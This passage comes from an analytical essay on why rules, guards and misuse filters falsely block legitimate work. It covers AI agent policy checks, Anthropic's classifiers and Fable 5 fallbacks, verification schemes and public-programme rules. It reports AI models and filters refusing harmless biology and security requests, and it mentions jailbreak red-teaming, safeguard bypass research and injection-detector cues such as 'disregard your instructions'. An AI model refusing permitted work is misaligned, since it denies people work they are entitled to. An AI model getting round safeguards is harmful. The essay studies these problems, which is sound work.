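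Three test tasks are far too few to estimate how often translations go wrong in general. The diagnosis is more valuable than the score, because the researchers examined the blocked cases and found the condition that blocked them. The published results for Salas's completeness contract don't allow that kind of diagnosis.

### How often a trained guard refuses legitimate requests

Some developers train a model to read the policy and judge each call instead of writing formal rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. It compared the resulting guard with Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model that had the policy in its instructions and checked its own calls. The second test set used groups of scenarios that were absent from the training data.

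| | Violations let through, familiar / new groups | Legitimate requests refused, familiar / new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.77% / 13.16% | 8.79% / 9.21% |
| Trained guard | 8.22% / 7.89% | 7.48% / 5.92% |

The guard made fewer errors of both kinds, but half of the test episodes were violations. If only 1% of requests led to violations, and the guard had the same error rates as on familiar groups, about 11% of its blocks would be correct.

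The new groups weren't very different from the earlier ones, since they came from the same simulator and the same ten rule templates. Tests elsewhere gave mixed results. On PolicyGuardBench, a collection of web tasks, training lowered the guard's false-block rate slightly, from 8.95% to 8.64%. In a small trial with 90 legitimate cases from another simulator, training raised the false-block rate by about 13 percentage points but cut the share of violations let through from 20% to 2%.

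The guard did worst on VIOLA, a set of records from teams of agents, where it wrongly blocked something in 12 of the 18 legitimate records (66.67%). Training wasn't the main cause, because the untrained model had already blocked 11. The records are also long, with about 15 calls each, and a single false alarm counts against the whole record. If the errors were independent, a false-block rate of 7% per call would produce this result. The corresponding rate in the home test is a little over 2%, so the guard was perhaps three times as likely to block a legitimate call on VIOLA, although the headline figures differ by a factor of nine.

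### Hard checks that raised task success

Blocking an agent's actions doesn't always reduce the work it completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four simple checks to an agent on the τ²-bench airline tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many runs.

The checks help because the airline's software carries out any properly formed command, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket, see no error and report success, although the booking was now wrong. Without the checks, 78% of failures were of this silent kind. A check blocks the change and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can look for a permitted solution. That reason may account for part of the gain. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes another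 system for checking calls, reports that explaining a denial led to more completed tasks than refusing without a reason for four of five models. With explanations, the system stopped every forbidden call without significantly changing task success.

The four checks in Reddy and colleagues' study test conditions that a program can check using the proposed call and the airline's records. For example, the cancellation check looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, without having to interpret the customer's words. The researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's own solution to see whether the block was correct.

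| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reservation eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the rules? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the passenger count stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation check covered the same part of the airline's policy that the translated rules got wrong. Its perfect record suggests that rules based on stored facts can be much safer than rules based on what a customer says. But reading stored facts is not enough on its own, since the baggage check also did this and 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong.

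Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline's policy and tested them on one set of 50 tasks. The repeat used the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones. A similar set of checks had no clear benefit in τ²-bench's shop, where the software already refuses forbidden changes. The success rate on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected attempts that the shop's software would have accepted.

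FORGE's hand-written rules also raised average success on τ²-bench across three stronger models, from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The agent still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs in which FORGE blocked an action.

Which condition a safety rule checks can matter even when every fact is in a database. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two checks for cases where a record changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. One check blocked the action if the record's version number had changed. The other rechecked the facts that made the action safe, such as whether a data snapshot had passed validation. After harmless changes, such as a new audit entry, the version check blocked 80% of actions and the second check blocked none. Both stopped every unsafe action that the second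 check's rules covered.

Palumbo and colleagues found a similar difference when they ran two policies on AgentDojo. One forbade important actions once the agent had read anything untrustworthy, and the agent completed 33.2% of unattacked tasks. The other depended on where the details of each action came from, such as whether the user had named the recipient, and the agent completed 62.5%. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either policy. Even the better policy substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, since the agent completed 83.7% with neither policy.

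A more exact condition can also miss more dangers. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their list of safety facts left out, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read the record. The check on those facts missed all five. The cruder version check stopped three, because those changes happened to alter the version number.

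## Misuse filters on frontier models and the professionals they stop

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also filter requests, because a model that explains a disease to a student could help someone else make a weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that an early prototype of its filters would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and that a 2026 version flagged 0.05%. But these are averages over all users, and the rate is probably much higher for biologists and security professionals, whose daily work resembles what the filters are meant to stop.

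### From a list of categories to a filter

The method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what people may and may not ask for. The researchers turn it into a filter in five steps:

1. They write the categories. In a version about chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
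2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers that fit each category.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples to make them more varied. Other examples imitate the ways attackers disguise a request.
4. The researchers add harmless text from paid contractors.
5. They train two classifiers on all of this. One scores the user's request, and the other scores the model's answer as the model writes it. If either score passes a threshold, the software stops the exchange.

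Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted categories essential for limiting false blocks, but they can list only the harmless work they think of. If nobody lists testing a river for pesticides, for example, the classifier has to rely on how closely a water chemist's question resembles other examples. Those examples don't include customers' real requests, so a working scientist's question comes from a different source, like the harmless texts from public collections in PIDS-Bench.

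### Refusals fell from 44% to 0.05%

The prototype was designed primarily to resist attack. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unfiltered model gives. But this design also led to the 44% refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made the prototype useless as a product.

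To reduce false blocks, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more.

| Filter | Weapons covered | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% |
| Revised filter | Same four types | About 1.74% |
| Revised filter | Chemical only | 0.38 percentage points more than with no filter |
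| 2026 successor | Same four types | 0.05% |

With the revised chemical filter, the model still refused over 95% of disguised requests of kinds that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without the filter. The filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to only about 19 extra refusals.

The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, is much cheaper because it has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes:

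probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of the model's internal numbers, *w* and *b* are values learned from the examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the whole exchange, and the software combines the two scores.

A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reached the second stage would have ended in a refusal. Filtering took 3.5% as much computing as it did in the previous generation. If that generation added roughly 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

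The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement because the two figures come from different rules, models and months of traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the two generations, the older design refused 0.073%, so the new one cut refusals by about a third. Testers also found serious weaknesses less often in the new design.

### Why 0.05% may not describe a biologist's experience

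The 0.05% figure includes both correct and false flags. If one exchange in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the filter catches it, four of the five flags in those 10,000 exchanges are false. This distinction matters at 0.05%, though it hardly mattered at 44%.

A bigger problem is that false blocks don't fall evenly on users. Suppose one request in 200 comes from a professional biologist or chemist, and all the false blocks fall on that group. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests would then block 10% of theirs.

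Some evidence suggests that refusal rates vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues report that their chemical filter raised refusals more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions than for general traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse the same share of a public collection of chats, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did. They don't give the rate for those requests, which would be more useful to a scientist than the average.

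### Fable 5 and the weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has much broader filters than these. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the software sends it to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. It does the same with suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. The user can't override the switch but usually still gets an answer, so a mistaken flag does less harm than an outright refusal would.

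Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It says they were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company didn't publish what share of those triggers were mistakes.

The filters also hindered people who test AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's benchmark scores may therefore partly reflect the weaker model's answers.

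In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A very broad filter was quick to build, and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

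Calculating a false-block rate from the 85% would require knowing how many fallbacks there were before the change and judging which ones were wrong. The change mostly helped doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

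Whether those blocks count as errors depends on the definition. Anthropic uses "false positive" for a classifier that fires on content outside its intended scope, and virology is inside the scope. If a vaccine researcher asks how to grow a virus and gets the weaker model, the classifier has worked as designed. But the rule is meant to stop people from making weapons, and the researcher isn't making one, so the block is an error when judged by the rule's purpose. A classifier could have no false positives by Anthropic's definition and still block every virologist. In NASA's terms, such a classifier would have passed verification but not yet been validated.

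Anthropic can reasonably defend its filters on the grounds that a request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A better classifier can learn to recognise a homework question, but people with opposite aims may type the same sentence.

### What biologists and security defenders report

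*Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, an article on the drug-industry news site pharmaphorum, describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and security. The article does not give the number of harmless requests affected.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested other Claude models by asking them to screen 200 items standing in for biological sequences, half of them harmless and half representing toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the 100 harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The two larger models also refused 57 and 71 of the toxin items. Those refusals were arguably false blocks too, since the task was to detect dangerous sequences. The results don't separate the model's own refusals from blocks by a filter, so they measure what a user would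 experience rather than the filter's error rate.

The evidence from computer security is thinner. On the website AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked one morning and approved for wider access the same afternoon. Another researcher, Andre Boyle, calls Anthropic's approval process broken, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program*. These are individual complaints, and neither shows how often such problems occur.

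A defender can also trigger a filter without asking for anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. For example, someone who uploads a server log and asks for a summary might get the weaker model because the log contains an attacker's commands. Liu found a similar weakness in injection detectors, which often blocked harmless records from an agent's tools.

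### Who qualifies for verified access

If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a company can check the person who sent it. Anthropic's scheme for security professionals began with one level of access and has had three since October 2026, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
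| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its business registration number and confirms that it has certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. For Specialized Access, the US government takes part in the review.

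Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability, an industry accreditation, or membership of a recognised security body. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates
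- a work document or client reference from the past 12 months

Most of these demands have a plausible purpose. A confirmed identity makes misuse easier to trace, and a client reference is some evidence that the work is real. But a person can do legitimate security testing without the required documents, just as many Arkansans worked without filing a report. A ten-month-old firm with two excellent testers doesn't qualify through the small-firm route. An independent tester whose clients have authorised every attack can't apply for the tier that covers this work because of their legal form, regardless of their skill or honesty.

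In some ways, the scheme is more flexible than Arkansas's monthly website report and closer to Nebraska's acceptance of declarations. It accepts several kinds of proof, gives applicants a lower tier while they wait if they qualify for one, and lets people who are turned down reapply after seven days.

Anthropic warns approved users that its models and classifiers may still refuse work that their tier allows. On most business products, an administrator also has to switch the access on, so a verified tester can remain blocked until that happens. In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) invited people who suspect a false positive to submit the details through a form, and promised that staff would review the specific block. The reports are useful evidence of errors, but like Nebraska's appeals, they leave out people who give up or use another product.

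Anthropic gives target waiting times, but not an approval rate or a figure for how often the filters still stop approved users' legitimate work. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether verification mostly fixes the problem or mostly stops professionals when they apply instead of when they send a request. Verification surely helps those who are approved, and two days is a short wait, but professionals who don't qualify may be no better off than before.

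Biologists have a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both programmes as ways to use the model's advanced abilities. The company provides that model only to vetted organisations.

OpenAI also filters biology requests. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology, followed by a second check that uses more compute if it is. The first check sends every biologist's request to the second, so the false-block rate depends on how well the second separates harmless biology from dangerous biology. AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April 2026. Neither source gives a false-block rate.

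### Why the laboratories accept false blocks

Anthropic mainly argues that a missed block can do far more harm than a false one. A false block sends a scientist to a weaker model, while a missed block could help someone make a biological weapon. If that is right, a filter could be worth having even if nearly all its blocks were false.

The argument depends on whether the model would add anything to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic tested this on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies, asking its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The strongest models outperformed specialised protein models, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. These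 results are evidence that the models can do parts of the work, but making a weapon requires much more than a correct prediction.

There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases are hard to interpret because the scientists' purpose is uncertain, and the same kind of uncertainty leads the filters to block legitimate work. Five cases can't show how many attacks the filters prevent, and no published figure allows a comparison with the number of scientists they stop.

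A weakness in a filter can also harm people who never misused the model. Three days after launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 under a US government directive. The government's concerns arose from a report by Amazon researchers on ways around the safeguards, according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry news service. The suspension blocked all requests to the model, including harmless ones, for more than two weeks. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added an improved classifier.

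In computer security the argument is less one-sided, because a false block can leave people exposed to attack. Security companies told SecurityBrief US that criminals don't face the same restrictions when they use AI to look for weaknesses. If a filter stops a defender from confirming that a flaw is exploitable, the flaw may go unfixed for longer. Some of these companies sell products that use the verified models, so they have an interest in wider access, but their point is still valid. Nobody has measured how much protection defenders lose this way.

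A company can also put off choosing between the two errors by delaying the model's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the essay disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models, but he didn't give an error rate or the standard they had to meet.

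A pause is the opposite of what Anthropic chose in June, when it released Fable 5 behind a crude filter. That put most of the burden on biologists and security professionals, while everyone else got the model early. A pause makes all users wait, which at least gives the company a commercial reason to fix the filter quickly.

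## Why rules fit their authors: what the cases share and where they differ

Most of the rules in these cases worked tolerably well on the inputs their authors had in mind and badly on inputs from elsewhere. Five causes can produce this pattern, though none explains every case: authors see too narrow a sample, conditions multiply, authors test their own rules, refusals hide mistakes, and authors get more blame for harm than for refusals.

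| Case | Who wrote the rule | What was foreign | False blocks | Missed blocks | Chance of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas's completeness contract | One researcher | Files from separate AI sessions | 7 of 7 complete files | 0 of 23 incomplete files | None |
| Meta's completeness alerts | Engineers running the model | Data features built by other teams | Too many for engineers to tolerate, no count | No count | Engineers could silence the alert |
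| Arkansas work reporting | State and federal officials | Enrollees' internet access, post and knowledge of the rule | At least 11,500 of 17,000 removals, by estimate | No count | Formal hearing on request |
| Jharkhand fingerprint check | Government officials | Households with no registered identity number | Those households received 10% less grain | No measurable fall in theft | One-time password, for people with a registered phone |
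| Philadelphia drug alert | Drug-safety specialists | Urgent orders the specialists hadn't foreseen | Four patients with delayed or missed treatment | No count | Phone call, for one of the two drugs |
| Coding benchmarks | The software's maintainers | Fixes by AI models | At least 82 of 500 tasks flawed (SWE-bench Verified) | Weak tests in 4.1% to 9.4% of tasks, by OpenAI's two reviews (SWE-Bench Pro) | None |
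| DeBERTa injection detector | Academic researchers | Harmless text from public collections | 31% of 872 texts | 1.3% of disguised attacks | None |
| AgentDojo policy moved to AgentDyn | A language model, with human review | Tasks from another benchmark | Completed tasks fell from 36 to 6 of 60 | No successful attacks | None reported |
| Misuse filters on Fable 5 | Anthropic's staff | Professional biology and security work | No published count | No published count | A weaker model's answer, and verified access for some |

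The false-block figures measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the cases. People documented most of these cases because something had gone wrong, so the table doesn't show how often rules fail in general.

### When a requirement and a convention always occur together

Suppose a manager reads 200 complete supplier files, and each contains the supplier's privacy rules in a document headed "Privacy policy". A check for the rules and a check for the heading would both accept all 200 files, so the manager can't tell from the files which check is right. The check for the heading is much easier to program.

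Incomplete files may not help the manager tell the two checks apart either. If the manager makes one by removing the whole document, the heading and the rules disappear together, and both checks correctly reject the file. Salas made the test's incomplete cases this way, by removing a class of document. The manager instead needs a file that has the rules under a different heading, or the heading with no rules beneath it.

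The same confusion is visible in one of the injection detectors. Shire and Kim could see which words made their word-frequency detector more likely to call a text an attack. Apart from very common words, these included "disregard", "instructions", "hidden" and "system". They are reasonable clues in a collection where attackers use them most. But words like "disregard" and "instructions" also appeared in 23% of the harmless texts from public collections, and references to systems, tools or context appeared in 39%. The detector gave a score of 0.72 to a question about why a phrase telling a model to disregard its instructions is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that resist attack, both above the blocking threshold of 0.5. The neural detectors probably learned something similar, but they can't be inspected in this way.

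Software tests draw on an even narrower sample, usually the one correct fix the maintainers had. OpenAI notes that maintainers write such tests to check a specific change, not to define a standard for every possible solution. In the Pylint task, the same patch introduced both the working feature and the function name `get_annotation`.

Work can also look incomplete to an outsider because its authors wrote it for each other. In a 1967 essay on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described how researchers found that a psychiatric clinic's patient files lacked much of the information they wanted. He argued that the staff had written the files for colleagues who knew the clinic and could fill the gaps themselves. The files served the clinic well but would have failed a completeness check based on the researchers' needs. GitHub issues are similar.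 OpenAI points out that people wrote them for collaboration, often in long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so an issue may omit things that everyone in the discussion knew.

A narrow sample doesn't explain the Indian ration checks or Anthropic's filters. The Indian government assured the Supreme Court that nobody would lose a benefit because authentication failed, so it knew that this could happen. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's first filter would stop nearly all biology questions. A few hundred more examples wouldn't have alerted either of them to a new problem.

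The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961) helps to separate these cases. In a passage quoted at the start of *Documents and professional practice* (Heath and Luff, 2009), Hart names two handicaps in regulating conduct in advance. The first is "our relative ignorance of fact", since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The second, in Hart's account, is that people haven't fully decided what they want. A town that bans vehicles from a park has cars in mind. When a child arrives with a motorised toy car, the town has to decide for the first time how much quiet it will give up for the child's pleasure. Hart used the term "open texture" for this feature of general rules, which have clear central cases and doubtful ones at the edges.

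The drug alert's missing exception for urgent warfarin looks like ignorance of fact, and more examples of real orders might have revealed the need for one. The virologist's question to Fable 5 is closer to Hart's other handicap, indeterminacy of aim. However many virologists' questions Anthropic read, it would still have to decide how much delay to vaccine research is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

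### Fifty conditions at 99% each

A rule with many conditions can refuse a lot of good work even if each condition is nearly right. Suppose a contract has 50 conditions and good files from outside meet each one 99% of the time. If the conditions are independent, the share of good files that pass is:

0.99 × 0.99 × … (50 times) = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The contract therefore refuses 39% of good files, although each condition looks almost perfect when reviewed on its own. The share of good files that pass would rise to 95% if each condition accepted 99.9% of them, and fall to 8% if each accepted 95%.

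Real conditions are rarely independent. A team that uses an unfamiliar date format will probably use it in every date field, so one habit can break several conditions at once. The 61% changes a great deal with the pattern of failures, even if each condition still fails on exactly 1% of good files:

| Pattern of failures | Good files that pass |
|---|---|
| No file fails more than one condition | 50% |
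| Failures are independent | 61% |
| Conditions fail in ten groups of five, and the groups are independent | 90% |
| The same files fail every condition | 99% |

Correlation raises the average pass rate but can leave one team with almost all of its good files refused. Suppose nine in ten good files come from teams that share the author's habits and meet each condition 99.9% of the time. The tenth comes from a newcomer whose files meet each condition 90.9% of the time, so the average is still 99%. Overall, about 86% of good files pass, well above 61%. But fewer than 1% of the newcomer's files pass, and the contract's owner would not see this from the average.

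Economists have studied the same arithmetic in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, compare ways of approving projects. If a committee of fixed size requires more members to agree, it approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. For example, take five reviewers who judge independently, each approving 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones:

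| Approvals needed | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

A contract in which every condition must hold works like a committee that needs a unanimous vote. Because a single failed condition rejects an input, the contract is very good at stopping bad inputs but bad at passing good ones. A series of reviews, where each office sees only what the previous office approved, has the same effect.

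Arkansas ended people's coverage only after they missed three months of reports in a year. Someone with an independent 90% chance of completing each monthly report would have had an 11% chance of losing coverage over 12 months. If one missed month had been enough, the chance would have been 72%. But misses weren't independent in practice. A person with no internet access would tend to miss every month, so the two-month allowance would only delay the loss of coverage.

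Among the other cases, multiplication clearly matters when a program applies one rule many times, as PIGuard did with the tool outputs in Liu's test and Shang and colleagues' trained guard did with VIOLA's long records.

When researchers examined the blocked work, though, they often found one bad condition. Correct fixes to Pylint failed because of a single unstated function name. An added condition about cancellations accounted for seven of the eight failures under the final translated airline policies. In Reddy and colleagues' study of hard checks, one check on baggage caused 40 of the 60 wrong blocks. The fingerprint check and the drug alert had few conditions to multiply. Multiplication may still explain Salas's result, since the conditions that failed there are unpublished.

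### Authors who test their own rules

People who write both a rule and its test cases tend to put the same conventions into both, so a fault already in the rule can survive testing. The clearest examples are Salas's 120 runs without a wrongful escalation and Shire and Kim's detector, which went from blocking half of the project's own harmless texts to blocking almost none.

Holding back some cases for testing doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same source as the rest. Zhang and colleagues divided each benchmark's attack cases in half, built their policies with one half and tested them on the other. This prevents a policy from memorising its test cases, but both halves of AgentDojo have the same tools, kinds of task and designers. The policy did well on the unseen half of AgentDojo but failed on AgentDyn.

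Shire and Kim's held-out test has a milder version of this weakness. About a quarter of its texts came from templates, which produce more uniform wording. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on the template texts and 0.983 on the rest. The easier template texts raised the average, and neither score indicated that there would be false blocks on outside text.

The coding benchmarks are a partial exception. Neither the people who assembled SWE-bench nor the developers who screened its tests for OpenAI wrote those tests, but the developers could see the maintainers' answer. In Philadelphia, the alert's designers tested it on other clinicians' real orders, and the trial revealed the harm within months.

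### Refusals that hide mistakes

A bank learns that it made a mistake when it grants a loan to someone who defaults, but not when it turns down someone who would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives this example and two others: an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, and a court learns whether a defendant returns without reoffending only if it grants bail.

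*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem in this way:

Y = Z × Y\*

Y\* is the true outcome, and Z is 1 if the outcome becomes visible and 0 if it doesn't. When Z is 0, the record contains a zero whatever Y\* was. For a validity rule, Z is 1 when the input passes.

An office that sees outcomes only for the inputs its rule passes can learn little about how well the rule works. For example, a rule blocks 100 of 1,000 inputs and passes 900, of which 890 turn out to be good and 10 bad. If all 100 blocked inputs were bad, the rule's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity was 100%. If all 100 were good, its sensitivity was zero and its specificity was 90%. The office's records would be identical in both cases, and more years of the same records wouldn't distinguish them.

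One statistical approach is to estimate the outcomes of refused inputs from similar inputs that passed. *Identification and Inference* obtains single estimates this way, but only under two assumptions. The first is that, among inputs with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is visible must be unrelated to what the outcome is. A judge who notices something about a defendant that isn't in the file can break this assumption. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of input has some chance of passing. A fixed hard stop gives a forbidden input no chance, so there may be no similar inputs to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

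A rule can also remove the evidence against it. Customers who type a space in their customer number get an error and try again without the space, so the database records only the ten digits. A programmer who later checks it will see no sign that good customers ever type spaces. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same kind of censoring wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. A new rule built from those records carries over the old rule's rejections.

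People who supply the records also adapt. Ginsberg, a psychologist who cites Garfinkel's essay, attributes distortions in clinical records partly to short-sighted adaptation. He says insurers and accrediting bodies should anticipate how their demands for data affect the people who write the records. If clinics learn which boxes an insurer checks, more files will pass even if treatment hasn't improved.

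The selective labels problem fits the public programmes best. Arkansas's records showed how many people it had removed, but it took a telephone survey to find that most of the target group met the requirement. Nebraska's figures and India's count of deleted ration cards have the same gap. Anthropic can count how often its filters trigger, but when a user goes elsewhere, it has no evidence of what the request was for.

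At Meta, by contrast, the completeness alert notified an engineer, so the model could keep running and the engineer could see that it still worked. This made false alarms visible, and the engineers soon stopped trusting the alert. The coding benchmarks also kept the evidence, because anyone with a rejected patch could read it and rerun the tests. But someone still needs a reason to look for visible errors, and OpenAI did not publish its audit of an August 2024 benchmark until February 2026.

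### More blame for harm than for refusals

A rule's author may also prefer false blocks because someone else pays for them. Let *p* be the probability that an input is bad, *M* the cost of a missed block and *F* the cost of a false one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If letting a bad input through does 50 times as much harm as blocking a good one, it makes sense to block any input with more than about a 2% chance of being bad. But if the rule's author answers for every bad input that gets through and feels only a tenth of the harm from blocking good ones, the author will block anything above about 0.2%. A careful author who fully understands the blocked work could still write such a rule.

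Zhang and colleagues make this asymmetry explicit in the instructions they published for the model that drafted their policies. Evidence from an attack may remove or restrict permissions but "must never grant a new benign permission", so an attack can only make the policy stricter. It is sensible not to let attackers widen an agent's permissions. The model was also told to keep updates small and conservative. It did see legitimate tasks that failed, which gave it some reason to loosen the policy.

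The sociologist Robert Merton described a related process in 1940. An organisation rewards its officials for following the rules, and following them gradually becomes a goal in its own right. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because the Antarctic voyage had interrupted the required five years of residence, even though the expedition was American and its ship sailed under the American flag. It's hard to see how refusing him served the purpose of the residence rule, whatever that was.

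The cases offer only indirect evidence about blame. No study includes interviews with the officials in Arkansas or Jharkhand about what they feared, and their rules may reflect how they weighed fraud or dependence against wrongful refusals rather than a fear of blame. Anthropic says it considers a missed block far worse than a wrongful one, which is a judgement about harm and not necessarily about blame. In Salas, the files were synthetic, so nobody could be blamed for an approval, but the contract still refused every complete file.

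The responses to the errors are more suggestive. Meta's engineers received the false alarms themselves and switched them off. Anthropic couldn't sell a model that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and it reduced that figure quickly. The Arkansans who lost coverage had no comparable power over the rule, and a judge stopped it. Three cases with many other differences don't prove much, but they fit the view that rule authors correct false blocks faster when they suffer the consequences themselves.

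### When formal rules work

These causes do not justify giving up written rules. *Fear of the formal*, an essay on organisation theory, blames many current problems in organisations on the belief that formality is a fraud to be got rid of. The completeness contract detected missing documents that Phi-4 did not account for. A clerk's discretion can also be as unfair as any form.

According to a review by Dobbin (2004), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe found in *When Formality Works* that formal rules must meet three conditions to succeed. A rule's categories must represent the real problem well enough to guide action, the people subject to the rule must be able to understand it, and there must be a way to correct it, as judges do when they reinterpret a law.

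Arkansas's rule failed on understanding because a third of the insured people in its target group had heard nothing about it. Jharkhand's fingerprint check failed on representation because it recorded who came to the shop, but the theft depended on how much grain the dealer handed over. Selective labels hinder correction because nobody reports when a refusal was wrong.

Stinchcombe's example of a good formal document is an architect's blueprint. It is exact about the parts that hold the building up and vague about details that subcontractors can settle better themselves, such as the layout of the wiring. The Pylint test rejects sound work over a detail that should have been left open in this way. The airline cancellation check in the study by Reddy and colleagues is closer to Stinchcombe's example, because it tested only facts that decide whether a passenger may cancel.

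Dobbin notes that Stinchcombe deliberately chose successful cases. The cases in the table are skewed toward failures, so comparing the two sets can suggest what matters but can't show how often formal rules succeed.

### Misfit, change over time and plain error

Not every false block comes from a clash between the author's habits and someone else's. Some rules were wrong from the start, and others became wrong as the world changed. In principle, three groups of good inputs can separate these problems:

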